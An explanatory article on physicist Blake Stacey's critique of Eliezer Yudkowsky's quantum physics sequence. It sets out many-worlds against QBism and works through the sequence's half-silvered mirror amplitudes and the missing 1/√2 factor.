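# Blake C. Stacey's critique of Eliezer Yudkowsky's quantum physics sequence

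## What Yudkowsky's quantum physics sequence argues

In the spring of 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, published a long series of blog posts on quantum mechanics. He argued that the many-worlds interpretation is so plainly the best reading of the theory that physicists should have settled on it decades earlier. Blake C. Stacey, a physicist who works on the foundations of quantum theory, says the series gets history, philosophy and mathematics wrong and teaches readers to distrust physicists.

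### The physics behind the dispute

Quantum mechanics is the theory physicists use to describe atoms, electrons, light and whatever these make up. It gives the probabilities of experimental results by assigning each possible outcome an amplitude, which is a complex number of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The probability of an outcome is the squared absolute value of its amplitude, a² + b². Physicists call this the Born rule, after Max Born. In *Collapse Postulates* (2008), one of the posts in the series, Yudkowsky gives the example of a photon, a particle of light, whose amplitude for being absorbed is −i/3. The squared absolute value is 1/9, so an experimenter should count about 111 absorptions in 1,000 runs.

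Amplitudes matter because, unlike probabilities, they can cancel. Suppose a photon can reach a detector by two routes, with an amplitude of 1/2 for one and −1/2 for the other. With only one route open, the photon would have a 1/4 probability of reaching the detector. With both open, the amplitudes sum to zero, and the photon never arrives. This is interference, which happens only when both routes leave everything involved in exactly the same final arrangement.

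The quantum state, or wavefunction, collects the amplitudes for all the possibilities of a system. When several alternatives have amplitudes other than zero, the system is in a superposition of them. Between measurements the state changes smoothly, according to the Schrödinger equation, and this equation is linear: a sum evolves into the sum of what its parts would have become. Linearity makes trouble as soon as a measuring device comes in. Let the photon above have amplitude −i/3 for absorption and √8/3 for passing through (the probabilities are then 1/9 and 8/9). A sensor that works properly in each case must end up in a joint superposition with the photon:

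(−i/3) [photon absorbed, sensor reads ABSORBED] + (√8/3) [photon passed, sensor reads PASSED]

If the Schrödinger equation also applies to people, anyone who looks at the sensor joins the superposition. Yet people only ever report one reading. Textbooks handle this with a further rule called collapse, under which the physicist responds to a measurement by replacing the state with one that fits the observed outcome. The measurement problem is that collapse is sudden and random, whereas change under the Schrödinger equation is smooth and deterministic, and the textbook rules do not specify which physical interactions count as measurements.

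Decoherence is part of most modern answers to it. *The Role of Decoherence in Quantum Mechanics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the theory of decoherence as the study of interactions between a system and its environment that suppress interference. Air molecules, stray light and the sensor end up in different arrangements depending on which alternative they interacted with. The alternatives then no longer lead to the same final arrangement, so their amplitudes cannot cancel. This follows from the Schrödinger equation with no extra rule. But both alternatives remain in the state, which leaves the question of what happened to the one nobody saw.

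An interpretation of quantum mechanics is an account of what its calculations describe, which physicists disagree about even though they agree on how to calculate. In Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, collapse never happens and every outcome occurs in some branch of the quantum state. "Copenhagen interpretation" is a loose name for the views of Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and others, and people often equate it with belief in collapse. In QBism, a quantum state expresses an agent's own expectations about the results of that agent's actions. Ordinary laboratory results can't show which of these views is right, because people who hold them use the same mathematics to predict those results. In *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson grants that evolving a quantum state of the early universe forward in time produces branches besides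 our own, but holds that present physics cannot answer whether anything makes them real.

### The series and its purpose

Yudkowsky began the series on 9 April 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. The posts later moved to LessWrong, the forum of the rationalists, a community that aims to reason better, largely with ideas from probability theory. His guide to the series, *The Quantum Physics Sequence* (2008), covers more than fifty posts besides the preliminary reading. They start with basic quantum mechanics and then compare interpretations. The next group is on "timeless physics", where he says he departs from standard physics into speculation. After that comes a group on what the preceding material implies about science.

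Yudkowsky offered the sequence as an introduction rather than a textbook. In the opening post, *Quantum Explanations* (2008), he wrote "I am not a physicist" and aimed to give readers a very basic but still mathematical grasp of the subject. In *Quantum Physics Revealed As Non-Mysterious* (2008), a shorter index, he wrote that readers would need algebra but no calculus. In the closing post, he called the material a starting point and hoped that readers would go on to study the relevant sciences at a higher technical level.

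In the closing post, Yudkowsky also gives his reasons for writing the sequence. Many-worlds was about the only case he knew in which the principles of science directly conflict with those of Bayesianism, the view that rational belief comes in degrees, which evidence should shift as probability theory prescribes. He thought that physicists were misusing the idea of simplicity and that the teaching of quantum mechanics was awful. He wanted to end a long argument among transhumanists about whether an exact duplicate of a person would be that person. He also said that he had to break his readers' trust in science, "even trust in physicists", because he did not think it possible to think and trust at the same time. He argued that many-worlds was a far clearer problem than those of artificial intelligence and that many scientists still could not get it right without an authority to follow, so his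 readers would have to aim well above the average scientist. He hoped, too, that people who saw how much argument lay behind this one confident opinion would suspect that his others had similar support.

LessWrong's *Quantum Physics* page also presents the physics as a way to introduce questions about rationality, reductionism and the philosophy of science.

### Taking the quantum state as real

Yudkowsky argues that confusion exists in people's models of the world, never in the world itself. He blames much of the confusion about quantum physics on courses that retrace its history, presenting matter as little billiard balls, then as waves, then somehow as both. He likens this to starting chemistry students on the four elements. He says an electron is always a mathematically different kind of thing from either a billiard ball or a wave. He therefore begins with the quantum state itself and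 takes a strictly realist view, on which the equations describe what is out there. In the same post, he warns that a sizable community of scientists disputes this view and says he will leave their views for later.

Realism lets Yudkowsky explain measurement without appealing to the mind. On his account, amplitudes belong to configurations, which are complete arrangements of all the particles in a system. Amplitudes add or cancel only when they arrive at the same configuration. If a sensor is placed on one of the photon's two routes, the configuration with the sensor tripped differs from the one with it untripped, so the interference stops. Early experimenters noticed that things behaved differently when they tried to measure them. Yudkowsky answers that any sensitive physical object in the path would have the same effect, whether or not anyone looks at it.

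### The same laws at every scale

The central argument is in *Many Worlds, One Best Guess* (2008). Gravity aside, experiments on photons, electrons and atoms support a simple set of laws. Nobody can check those laws in detail on a human being, who has far too many particles. Yudkowsky argues that we should assume they apply to people anyway, for the same reason that we assume all electrons have the same spin and do not add "unless they are part of an entangled system that weighs more than 1 gram". Chemistry works in bulk as quantum theory predicts, and physicists had verified superposition in steadily larger objects.

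He then applies the laws to Schrödinger's cat. An unstable atom goes into a superposition of decaying and not decaying. The superposition spreads to the sensor next to the atom, the explosive wired to the sensor, the cat, and the person who opens the box. The brain that sees a dead cat and the brain that sees a live one differ in the positions of a vast number of particles, so any interference between them would show up only around the 10³⁰th decimal place. Each brain therefore sees one cat rather than a blur, which matches what people experience.

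So Yudkowsky says that the other versions of the observer, and the other Earths they live on, are "not supposed additionally". He argues that they follow from extending the known laws, whereas anyone who believes in a single world has to add something.

### Counting laws and not worlds

An obvious objection to many-worlds is that it violates Occam's razor, the principle that one should not multiply entities beyond necessity. Yudkowsky replies in *Decoherence is Simple* (2008), where "decoherence" is his name for many-worlds. He argues that simplicity must be measured numerically, and that counting words is a poor measure because "the woman down the street is a witch; she did it" is a very short explanation of anything. He instead uses Solomonoff induction, a formal scheme in which each hypothesis is a computer program that predicts the data. A program ℓ bits long gets a prior probability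 (its probability before any evidence) of 2^−ℓ, so ten extra bits make a hypothesis 1,024 times less probable a priori.

The scheme penalizes a theory for the length of its program, but not for the memory the program uses when it runs. A gram of hydrogen contains about six hundred billion trillion atoms, and a short set of laws covers them all. A theory with a separate law for each atom would need a far longer program. Yudkowsky adds that what counts against a theory is anything it has to specify individually, and many-worlds does not specify its worlds individually because its laws generate them.

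Yudkowsky also argues from history that a version of Occam's razor that penalized large universes would have failed each time the known universe grew. People once used the razor against the suggestion that nebulae were distant galaxies, for example, because it implied so many more stars. He also considers a spaceship that travels so far that the expansion of space puts it out of reach for good. Counting objects favors the theory that the ship vanishes at that point, but Yudkowsky thinks everyone should prefer the theory that it carries on, because vanishing would require an extra law.

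Yudkowsky regards collapse as an extra law of this kind, and *Collapse Postulates* lists eight ways in which it would be unique. It would be the only process in quantum mechanics that is non-linear, discontinuous, non-local in the space of configurations, or non-unitary (unitary changes can in principle run backwards). It would also be the only process in all of physics that is inherently random, takes many different starting conditions to the same result, breaks the combined symmetry of charge, space and time known as CPT, or sends an influence faster than light.

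He puts most weight on the last of these. The argument involves two entangled photons, whose joint state does not split into a separate state for each. Two people light-years apart each measure one photon's polarization, at angles 20 degrees apart. Each person gets either result half the time, but when they meet and compare, their results match only about 12 percent of the time. Bell's theorem rules out the explanation that the photons had matching properties from the start. Yudkowsky concludes that if each measurement had just one outcome, one photon's result would have to change the other's odds instantly, which special relativity forbids. If all the outcomes occur, nothing has to travel between the photons, and the 12 percent describes which versions of the two people later meet. He allows that this reasoning may contain an assumption he has missed.

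### The verdict, and why physicists had not reached it

The last piece is Bayes's theorem, which Yudkowsky sets out in *Decoherence is Falsifiable and Testable* (2008). For a hypothesis Aᵢ and evidence B,

P(Aᵢ | B) = P(B | Aᵢ) P(Aᵢ) / Σⱼ P(B | Aⱼ) P(Aⱼ)

Yudkowsky argues that when two hypotheses give the same probability to everything anyone has observed, the evidence doesn't change their relative odds, so the priors decide. Many-worlds makes the same predictions with a shorter set of laws, so it is more probable. He concludes that it "wins outright given our current state of evidence" and that the debate should have ended over fifty years earlier. He does not call it certain, ranking it below the existence of trees and beside the claim that spinning black holes conserve angular momentum, which he had not seen anyone check but saw no reason to doubt.

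Yudkowsky attributes physicists' failure to agree on many-worlds partly to historical accident. Early physicists assumed that a measurement has one outcome, so they invented collapse to guarantee it, and the idea became entrenched. He thinks that if they had applied the quantum laws to everything from the start, collapse would now look like a crackpot theory. He also holds that many physicists lack a mathematical grasp of Occam's razor, and that others keep quiet to protect their careers, whereas he had no tenure to lose and could speak plainly.

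Yudkowsky objects to the rules of science, but he does not accuse the early physicists of breaking them. By "Science" he means a social practice in which people may pursue any idea that experiment has not refuted, and in which experiment settles who was right. The practice exists because a community cannot count on its members to reason well. Bayesian reasoning does not allow the same freedom, because the available evidence already fixes an exact degree of belief, whether or not anyone can calculate it. The two agree when experimental evidence is overwhelming, but when rival theories predict the same results for every experiment so far, the rules of science let a scientist believe either one, while probability theory already favors one of them.

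Yudkowsky adds that science depends on people who can recognize promising hypotheses before they are tested. Somebody has to choose which ones are worth ten years of testing, and there are too many possible answers for anyone to find the true one by luck. His example is Albert Einstein, who was confident of the right theory before there was public proof.

### What he left open

Decoherence is gradual, so Yudkowsky gives no exact moment at which one world becomes two. He compares asking for one to asking when a heap of sand, losing grains one by one, stops being a heap.

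The origin of the Born rule troubled him more. In the photon example, one version of the person at the sensor reads ABSORBED and another reads PASSED. Counting them suggests a probability of 1/2 for each, but experiments give 1/9 and 8/9. "There is no known reason for the Born probabilities", he wrote, and in his guide he called this the last serious mystery in quantum physics. He found interesting a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson, in which leakage from large branches disrupts far smaller ones and the Born probabilities emerge from what is left. He was suspicious of attempts by David Deutsch, David Wallace and others to derive the rule from the theory of rational choice. He thought that a person who cared nothing about the worlds in which they lost a quantum lottery would still mostly wake up in one of those worlds, and that this fact needed explaining.

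Physicists still argue over whether the rules for measurement follow from the rest of the theory. Masanes, Galley and Müller argued that they do, given an added assumption about estimating states. Kent replied in *The measurement postulates of quantum mechanics are not redundant* (2025) with explicit non-quantum rules that meet all their conditions. Yudkowsky hoped for a solution without new fundamental laws, but conceded that it might involve a law whose effects are too faint to detect in small systems but become large in big ones. He accepted that such a law might even leave only a single world, but saw no more reason to look for it than for a law that puts the Earth at the center of the universe.

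## What Stacey says is wrong with the sequence

Yudkowsky considers whether the quantum state collapses, but assumes in both cases that it is real. Stacey rejects that assumption. His known criticism of the sequence consists of a few forum remarks, and he has published no point-by-point review. The best guide to what he would say at length is his papers, many of which develop QBism, although they don't discuss Yudkowsky.

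### Quantum states as expectations

In *FAQBism*, DeBrota and Stacey (2018) define a quantum measurement as an action an agent takes on the outside world, and its outcome as an experience the agent has. A quantum state expresses one agent's expectations, and no physical fact singles out one state as correct, so two agents can assign different states to the same atom without either making a mistake.

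QBists take their view of probability from a strict school associated with Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. In this school, a probability is a person's commitment to bet at certain odds. The rules of probability keep those bets consistent with one another but don't determine the starting odds. Yudkowsky is also a Bayesian, but he holds that the available evidence fixes an exact degree of belief. DeBrota and Stacey deny that a correct probability exists.

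DeBrota and Stacey give an example with two qubits, the simplest quantum systems. The states + and − are the superpositions (0 + 1)/√2 and (0 − 1)/√2, which a suitable measurement can tell apart perfectly. Alice thinks the qubits are equally likely to be both in state 0 or both in state +. Bob thinks they are equally likely to be both in state 0 or both in state −. Alice and Bob then test whether the first qubit is 0 or 1, and get 1. That rules out state 0, so Alice is now certain that the second qubit is in state +, and Bob is certain that it is in state −. They disagree even though both updated correctly on the same result. One more measurement would prove at least one of them wrong, but DeBrota and Stacey use the example to illustrate more generally that people who start with different beliefs need not come to agree when they see the same data.

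This doesn't mean that anything goes. DeBrota and Stacey regard the Born rule as an objective standard for how an agent's expectations should fit together. They write it in terms of a reference measurement with outcomes Hᵢ, which the agent imagines making before the measurement of interest. If the reference measurement merely revealed properties that were already there, the probability of a later outcome D would be

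P(D) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(D | Hᵢ)

For the best available choice of reference measurement, the quantum rule is instead

Q(D) = Σᵢ [(d + 1) P(Hᵢ) − 1/d] P(D | Hᵢ)

Here d is the dimension of the system, which is 2 for a qubit, and the reference measurement has d² outcomes. Suppose Alice gives the four outcomes for a qubit probabilities of 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The first formula averages the four conditional probabilities, using these values as weights. In the second, the bracketed terms equal 1, 0, 0 and 0, so her probability for D is P(D | H₁). Both formulas contain only probabilities, with no amplitudes, and QBists look for what is distinctive about the quantum world in the difference between them.

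### Collapse without a physical process

If a quantum state is a set of expectations, collapse is an agent revising them after learning something. Yudkowsky's complaints in *Collapse Postulates* are about collapse as a physical process, which QBists don't believe in either.

That includes his main complaint, that collapse would send an influence faster than light. DeBrota and Stacey describe an entangled pair of qubits, one on Earth with Alice and the other on Mars. Measuring hers changes what Alice expects to find if she travels to Mars and measures the other one, but it changes nothing on Mars. Bell's theorem rules out "local realism", and QBists respond by keeping locality and giving up realism, in the theorem's specialized sense of the word. Their position has a considerable drawback, since they also hold that a measurement outcome is valid only for the agent who experiences it.

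Interference, which Yudkowsky uses to introduce amplitudes, does not settle whether amplitudes are real. Fuchs and Stacey (2016), in *QBism*, describe a toy model by the physicist Robert Spekkens in which each object has four possible configurations. Identifying an object's configuration takes two bits of information, but observers can never have more than one bit. Their states of uncertainty reproduce more than two dozen quantum phenomena, including interference, even though the limit on knowledge is the only strange feature of the model. The model cannot reproduce violations of Bell's inequalities. Fuchs and Stacey conclude that quantum states are a kind of information, but not information about hidden configurations.

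Stacey has applied the same reasoning to the physicist and popular writer Sean Carroll, who argued in a 2010 book that the wavefunction must be real and not just a device for keeping track of probabilities. In *Misreading EPR* (2018), Stacey calls this claim unfounded because probabilities for mutually exclusive experiments need not fit together as classical physics assumes. On this view, each probability in an interference experiment is ordinary, and only the way they combine is odd.

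QBism leaves a good deal unexplained. DeBrota and Stacey reject solipsism, but concede that QBists cannot yet say what the world is made of, and say that finding out is the goal of their research rather than its premise. They also report an objection from the philosopher Wayne Myrvold, who asks why the designer of a nuclear waste store should care about decays centuries after the designer's death if quantum theory only guides people's expectations about their own future experiences. They answer that the agent can be a community, much as people buy life insurance because they see their family as an extension of themselves. This answer explains how someone could use the theory for such a purpose, but it explains little about what the atoms will be doing, which a realist such as Yudkowsky wants to know.

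### The case against many-worlds

DeBrota and Stacey say that QBism and many-worlds are "genuinely contradictory". Everett's view requires a physical quantum state for the whole universe, from which one could in principle work out the single correct state of any part. In QBism, no quantum state has that status.

Stacey and his coauthors also object to how Everett's followers handle probability. If every outcome occurs, it is unclear what it means for one of them to have a probability of 1/9. DeBrota and Stacey say that attempts to derive the Born rule can produce numerical weights, but that nothing justifies calling them probabilities. Fuchs and Stacey suspect that the derivations bring back as much vagueness as they remove, and joke that their success seems to depend on whether they are judged in Oxford or Cambridge.

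The objection also affects Yudkowsky's use of Bayes's theorem, because he assumes that many-worlds and collapse make the same predictions. Fuchs and Stacey doubt that every interpretation yields predictions when examined strictly. An Everettian could add the Born rule as a law, and since collapse theories need it too, Yudkowsky could still argue that many-worlds has fewer laws. But he would then have to explain what the rule is about in a universe where everything happens.

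Another complaint is that many-worlds explains too little. Fuchs and Stacey want to derive quantum theory from a few physical principles, as physicists can derive special relativity, and they say nobody could recover any of the theory's structure by starting from the idea of many worlds. DeBrota and Stacey add that one could invent a many-worlds interpretation of Spekkens's toy model, but it would be contrived and reveal nothing about the model. An Everettian could fairly reply that the toy model has hidden configurations by design, so extra worlds are obviously unnecessary there, whereas Bell's theorem rules out local hidden configurations of that sort in nature.

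They also quote a 2002 letter in which Fuchs calls the Everett view egocentric because it assumes that the whole universe follows a scheme that fits inside a physicist's head. This is closer to a statement of taste than an argument, since Fuchs gives no reason in the letter to expect long laws, while Yudkowsky's version of Occam's razor at least gives a reason to favor short ones.

### The forum remarks

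Around 2024, Stacey opened a thread on a forum whose members mock the rationalists and related movements. He asked for books that would correct what he saw as those movements' superficial version of science. He wrote that LessWrong had no filter against mathematical cranks and that Yudkowsky's statements about organic chemistry "boggle the educated mind". He added that formal study is sometimes decisive, but that some people who try to teach themselves can succeed.

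The best-known charges against the quantum posts come from a comment in that thread. Its writer had considered assembling "a kind of anti-Sequence reading list about quantum mechanics", and accused the Sequences (Yudkowsky's collected posts) of "bad history, caricatured philosophy and mathematics that ranges from turgid to incorrect". The writer added that a better understanding was not available in one place, and that even the good papers lacked the emotional pull of being told that everything Yudkowsky taught was wrong. The surviving copy of the comment has no user name, but it is reasonable to infer that Stacey wrote it, since he started the thread and the comment continues its project. The comment gives no examples of historical, philosophical or mathematical errors.

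The claim that the sequence turns readers against physicists is less clearly Stacey's. It comes from a thread about an email by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A commenter wrote that Yudkowsky had used enough words to teach quantum mechanics, but that his real goal was to "convince the reader that physicists are all wrong about physics". This comment also has no user name in the surviving copy, and nothing in it points to Stacey. The comment is partly right, since Yudkowsky did set out to weaken trust in physicists, but he disputes their interpretations, not their equations or experimental results.

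Stacey's papers suggest what "bad history" might refer to. DeBrota and Stacey call the idea of a unified Copenhagen interpretation a myth of the 1950s and would drop the term, because Bohr, Heisenberg, Wolfgang Pauli and others held different views. Fuchs and Stacey list fourteen families of interpretation besides their own and call the list far from complete. On that view, a contest between many-worlds and collapse leaves out most of the field.

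### What he recommends instead

The reading recommendations Stacey has co-written tend to favor his own view, QBism. DeBrota and Stacey suggest Hans von Baeyer's *QBism* for general readers and an introductory essay by Fuchs, David Mermin and Rüdiger Schack for those who know the standard mathematics. For probability they recommend *Ten Great Ideas about Chance*, by Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms, whose approach is close to their own. They also recommend the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on QBism, by Richard Healey, who is not a QBist.

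On the forum, Stacey pointed to two quantum computing textbooks, Mermin's *Quantum Computer Science* and Eleanor Rieffel and Wolfgang Polak's *Quantum Computing: A Gentle Introduction*. An unsigned comment in a 2025 follow-up to the science books thread recommends Diaconis and Skyrms again, along with Barton Zwiebach's *Mastering Quantum Mechanics*, a university textbook that revisits the same topics at increasing levels of difficulty. A newcomer who wants to learn the physics without first choosing an interpretation would do better with the textbooks than with von Baeyer.

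### How he reviews other authors

Stacey has written in detail about other popular treatments of quantum theory, including Adam Becker's *What Is Real?* (2018), which attacks Bohr's views. Stacey objects to its account of EPR, a 1935 thought experiment by Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen. They imagined two entangled particles, far apart. An experimenter can measure either the position or the momentum of the near particle and so predict the same property of the far one. Nothing done to the near particle should disturb the far one, so the three physicists concluded that the far one must have had both properties all along.

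In early printings of Becker's book, the experimenter measures the momentum of one particle and then "simply" measures the position of the other. Stacey points out that this assumes what EPR set out to prove, that a direct measurement reveals a property the particle already had. Becker's account also leaves out the choice between two incompatible experiments, which was the center of Bohr's reply. Later printings corrected this. Stacey found related errors in a textbook by the Nobel laureate Steven Weinberg, so he does not treat such mistakes as a failing of outsiders. The unsigned 2025 comment repeats the complaint about Becker and says that his book, unlike the Sequences, is not cultish.

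In 2025 Stacey also posted a long review of Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus*, a 2013 book based on lectures. Because the review is about Aaronson, Stacey's detailed objections to Yudkowsky can only be inferred from it. He says that Aaronson caricatures Bohr "to the point of absurdity". He considers Aaronson's central message, that quantum mechanics is about information, defensible. But physicists who agree with it disagree about whose information it is and what it is about, and Stacey complains that Aaronson treats their views as one. He also dislikes the book's tone, which he likens to that of someone who holds "the one true nerd opinion" and finds everything in it simple and evident.

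One of Stacey's technical objections is to Aaronson's argument that amplitudes must be complex. Aaronson reasons that it should be possible to carry out any one-second operation for only half a second, and that with real numbers some operations have no halfway point. Stacey answers that this is true of reflections but not of rotations, which can always be halved. A theory with real amplitudes could allow only rotations, and he says this would be the proper counterpart of ordinary quantum theory. He is not known to have said anything this precise about the sequence.

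Aaronson also complains, as Yudkowsky does, that physics courses teach quantum mechanics in historical order and take years to reach amplitudes. Stacey replies that he encountered complex amplitudes in his first term at college. He adds that the courses are not really historical, because the physicists who built the theory knew far more classical physics than today's students do. But Fuchs and Stacey write that "historical" teaching is almost always a caricature that adds to students' confusion, and that physicists still lack a principled understanding of quantum mechanics. Stacey is therefore closer to Yudkowsky on teaching than the forum remarks suggest. They differ on where to start, since Yudkowsky would teach students from the outset that the quantum state is real, while Stacey thinks physicists have yet to find the right starting principles.

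## Whether the physics in the sequence is correct

In the forum comment, the writer, probably Stacey, accuses the Sequences of incorrect mathematics but gives no examples. The example other critics cite most is about mirrors and comes from *Configurations and Amplitude*, an early post in the series. Anyone can check it with a few lines of arithmetic.

### The half-silvered mirrors

A half-silvered mirror reflects half the light that hits it and lets the rest through. Yudkowsky's rule for a single photon hitting such a mirror is to multiply its amplitude by 1 if it goes straight on and by i if the mirror deflects it. In the copy of the post on Read the Sequences, a website that reprints the series, a photon reaches a mirror with amplitude −1 and leaves with amplitude −i toward one detector and −1 toward the other. Both amplitudes have a squared absolute value of 1, and Yudkowsky treats these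 squares as ratios, so each detector should register half the photons.

A two-path interferometer is a better test. One half-silvered mirror splits the photon's route in two, a full mirror turns each route through a right angle, and the routes meet at a second half-silvered mirror with a detector beyond each exit. Start with amplitude 1. After the first mirror, the straight route carries 1 and the deflected route carries i. In Yudkowsky's version the full mirrors also multiply by i, so the routes now carry i and −1. Each route then feeds both detectors:

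Detector 1: (i × 1) + (−1 × i) = i − i = 0

Detector 2: (i × i) + (−1 × 1) = −1 − 1 = −2

Yudkowsky concludes that every photon should arrive at detector 2, which is correct when the routes are equally long. But he calculates amplitudes of 0 at detector 1 and −2 at detector 2, and −2 can't be the actual amplitude, because its square is 4 and no probability exceeds 1. He left out a factor of 1/√2 at each half-silvered mirror. Each route includes two of these mirrors, so the missing factor is 1/2. Restoring it gives amplitudes of 0 and −1, and probabilities of 0 and 1.

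An ordinary full mirror multiplies the amplitude by −1, not i, but this doesn't affect the result. With −1, the amplitudes of the two routes after the full mirrors are −1 and −i. The amplitudes at the detectors are then −1 + 1 = 0 and −i − i = −2i, which the missing factor reduces to −i. The probabilities are still 0 and 1, because both routes gain the same factor, and a shared factor of magnitude 1 doesn't change the probabilities.

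The i at the half-silvered mirrors is a valid convention that textbooks often use. It stands for a quarter-wavelength shift between the reflected and the transmitted light. In the physics forum post *Photon stream impinging on half silvered mirror*, Billyneutron asks about the same rule, with the state after the mirror written as B + iC, where C is the reflected light. That version also leaves out the 1/√2. The i describes a symmetric beam splitter, which treats light from either side alike. In the usual simplified account of a half-silvered mirror, reflection from the front multiplies the amplitude by −1 and from the back by 1.

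Critics who replace the i with −1 make matters worse. A footnote to Yudkowsky's post offers that correction without distinguishing between reflections off the front and back of a mirror. If every reflection multiplies the amplitude by −1, the amplitudes on the two routes are 1 and −1 after the first mirror, and −1 and 1 after the full mirrors. The amplitudes at the detectors are then −2 and 2, or −1 and 1 after scaling. Each detector would be certain to register a photon, although only one photon went in.

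### Where the shortcut fails

Leaving out the 1/√2 does no harm as long as every possible route includes the same number of half-silvered mirrors, because the error is then the same for every route and the ratios are still correct. A reader who applies the rule to other arrangements will get wrong answers. For example, if someone puts a third detector on one of the two routes, just after the first mirror, a photon that ends there has met one half-silvered mirror, while a photon that reaches detector 1 or 2 has met two. The numbers also differ if someone replaces one of the full mirrors with a half-silvered one, so that some photons escape.

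| Arrangement | With the 1/√2 | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original interferometer | 0% and 100% | 0% and 100% |
| Third detector on one route | 50% at the third detector, 25% at each of the others | One third at each detector |
| One full mirror replaced | 25% escape, 2.1% at detector 1, 72.9% at detector 2 | 20% escape, none at detector 1, 80% at detector 2 |

One LessWrong reader noticed the problem, restored the factor and got the expected 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 for a case with three outcomes. The same reader then got stuck on another arrangement, in which a deflected photon reaches a detector and an undeflected one goes around a loop and back to the start. Adding the amplitudes for no laps, one lap, two laps and so on gives

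1/√2 + 1/2 + 1/(2√2) + … = 1 + √2

which is far too large. The mistake is to add amplitudes at all. A photon that has done a lap arrives later, and if the difference in arrival time is large enough to detect, the arrivals are different configurations. Their probabilities add instead, and 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Yudkowsky does teach that amplitudes add only when they lead to the same configuration, but the reader had not seen how to apply this to time.

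### A corrected introduction

About fifteen years after the series appeared, a physicist with a doctorate in computational quantum chemistry rewrote three of its opening posts for LessWrong to correct the mathematics. The physicist thanked Stacey for looking over the text, but the criticisms are the physicist's own. The rewrite restores the 1/√2, distinguishes the front of a mirror from the back, and explains that an amplitude's phase, its direction in the complex plane, changes as the photon travels. The physicist complains that the three original posts never use the word "phase", so a curious reader would not know what to look up.

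The physicist considers the error with the i fairly minor but the missing factor of 1/√2 unforgivable. Without that factor, the numbers don't conserve probability, so they aren't amplitudes. A reader who learns to use them will struggle with later questions about the Born rule. The physicist's harshest judgment is that the posts contain enough mathematics to intimidate a newcomer but not enough to be correct or useful.

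The rewrite has slips of its own. Partway through, it switches which detector receives all the photons. It also wrongly says that Yudkowsky's rule predicts that half the photons escape into space when a half-silvered mirror replaces a full one. Under that rule, the detector's number is −2, which squares to 4, and the escaping photon's square is 1, so the rule predicts that 20 percent escape. The correct answer is 25 percent, so the criticism still holds.

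Yudkowsky's rule does give the right result for the two-photon experiment that the rewrite also covers. Two identical photons meet at a half-silvered mirror from different sides. If both go straight on, the amplitude is 1 × 1 = 1, and if the mirror deflects both, it is i × i = −1. Either way one photon ends up at each detector, so the two amplitudes cancel and the photons always reach the same detector. Experimenters have confirmed this. The result is striking because the two histories that cancel are histories of the pair, so it can't be described as part of one photon interfering with part of another.

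A many-worlds supporter replied that the physicist had been uncharitable, since Yudkowsky had said he was not writing a textbook and a commenter had pointed out the missing constraint more than ten years earlier. The supporter expected Yudkowsky to solve such problems correctly on a test, and argued that how much to simplify was therefore a question about teaching, on which a physicist had no special authority. The physicist answered that "incorrect math is incorrect math" and that leaving a known mistake in place for a decade was worse than not knowing about it. The physicist added that for every reader who found the correction in the comments, dozens more would have accepted the error or decided that they were too stupid to follow.

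The physicist has the stronger argument here. Even if Yudkowsky could have solved the problems, that is little evidence of what his readers learned, and he could have included the factor by adding one sentence to the post.

The two also disagreed about what a photon is. The supporter said a photon simply is the amplitudes, including those on the route where no detector fires. The physicist replied that amplitudes belong to arrangements of everything in the system. For N electrons, the quantum state depends on 3N position coordinates, so no part of the amplitude belongs to any one electron. The physicist was defending what Yudkowsky himself teaches about configurations.

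Other readers found the rewrite hard to follow. One was confused by a formula with three undefined symbols and stopped a little later at a fourth, and another thought it rushed the technical parts. A third objected to starting with the interferometer in either version. Classical light waves also split and interfere, so until the two-photon experiment almost nothing in the example is distinctively quantum except the assumption that light arrives in single photons.

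### The question on Physics StackExchange

A few years after Yudkowsky finished the series, a LessWrong user asked on Physics StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, what errors someone would learn from it. One answer, from a friend of the person asking, pointed out the i at the mirrors. Ron Maimon, a self-taught contributor without a doctorate, wrote the answer that was at first the most popular. According to LessWrong readers who discussed it, he mainly thought the series was too long and too easy, and wanted much more mathematics.

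Scott Aaronson's answer soon had as many votes. He had enjoyed the series and called its approach "exactly what you should and must do" when explaining quantum mechanics to non-physicists. He had two criticisms, both about Yudkowsky's claim that the debate over many-worlds is one-sided. One of them rests on the sequence's omission of mixed states.

The sequence deals with pure states, which a list of amplitudes describes completely. Aaronson pointed out that in practice people almost always meet mixed states, which combine amplitudes with ordinary probabilities. Physicists write mixed states as tables of numbers called density matrices. For a qubit with amplitudes a and b, the diagonal entries are |a|² and |b|², and the other two are ab* and a*b, where the star reverses the sign of the imaginary part. To describe a qubit that might be in either of two states, a physicist averages their matrices.

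Suppose Alice tosses a coin to decide whether to prepare a qubit in state |0⟩ or |1⟩. Her density matrix is the average of the matrices for the two states, with 1/2 in each diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere. Now suppose Bob tosses a coin to choose between the superpositions |+⟩ and |−⟩, which are (|0⟩ ± |1⟩)/√2. Both of their matrices have 1/2 in each diagonal entry. The off-diagonal entries are 1/2 for |+⟩ and −1/2 for |−⟩, so they average to 0. Alice and Bob therefore have the same density matrix, and no measurement on the qubits alone can distinguish hers from his.

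The example complicates a neat division between amplitudes in the world and probabilities in the mind, because the same matrix can be split into the two in infinitely many ways. Aaronson said that if he hadn't known about mixed states, he too would probably have dismissed the idea that quantum states are states of knowledge as nonsense. A believer in many-worlds can reply that any mixed state can be treated as part of a larger pure state. A former professional physicist who shares Yudkowsky's confidence in many-worlds said that understanding mixed states had not changed his mind. The omission therefore doesn't refute Yudkowsky, but it leaves his readers unaware of one of the main reasons some physicists disagree with him.

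Density matrices also have practical uses that the sequence's readers miss. In a comment addressed to Yudkowsky, Aaronson used them to explain why nothing done to one half of an entangled pair shows up at the other. If ρ_AB is the joint state of systems A and B, and U_A is an operation on A alone, then

Tr_A[U_A ρ_AB U_A*] = ρ_B

Tr_A means summing over the possibilities for A, which leaves a density matrix for B. The star here denotes the inverse operation. The result is the same whatever U_A is, so nobody at B can detect U_A. Pure states alone cannot describe the state of one entangled photon, although Yudkowsky's argument against collapse depends on such photons.

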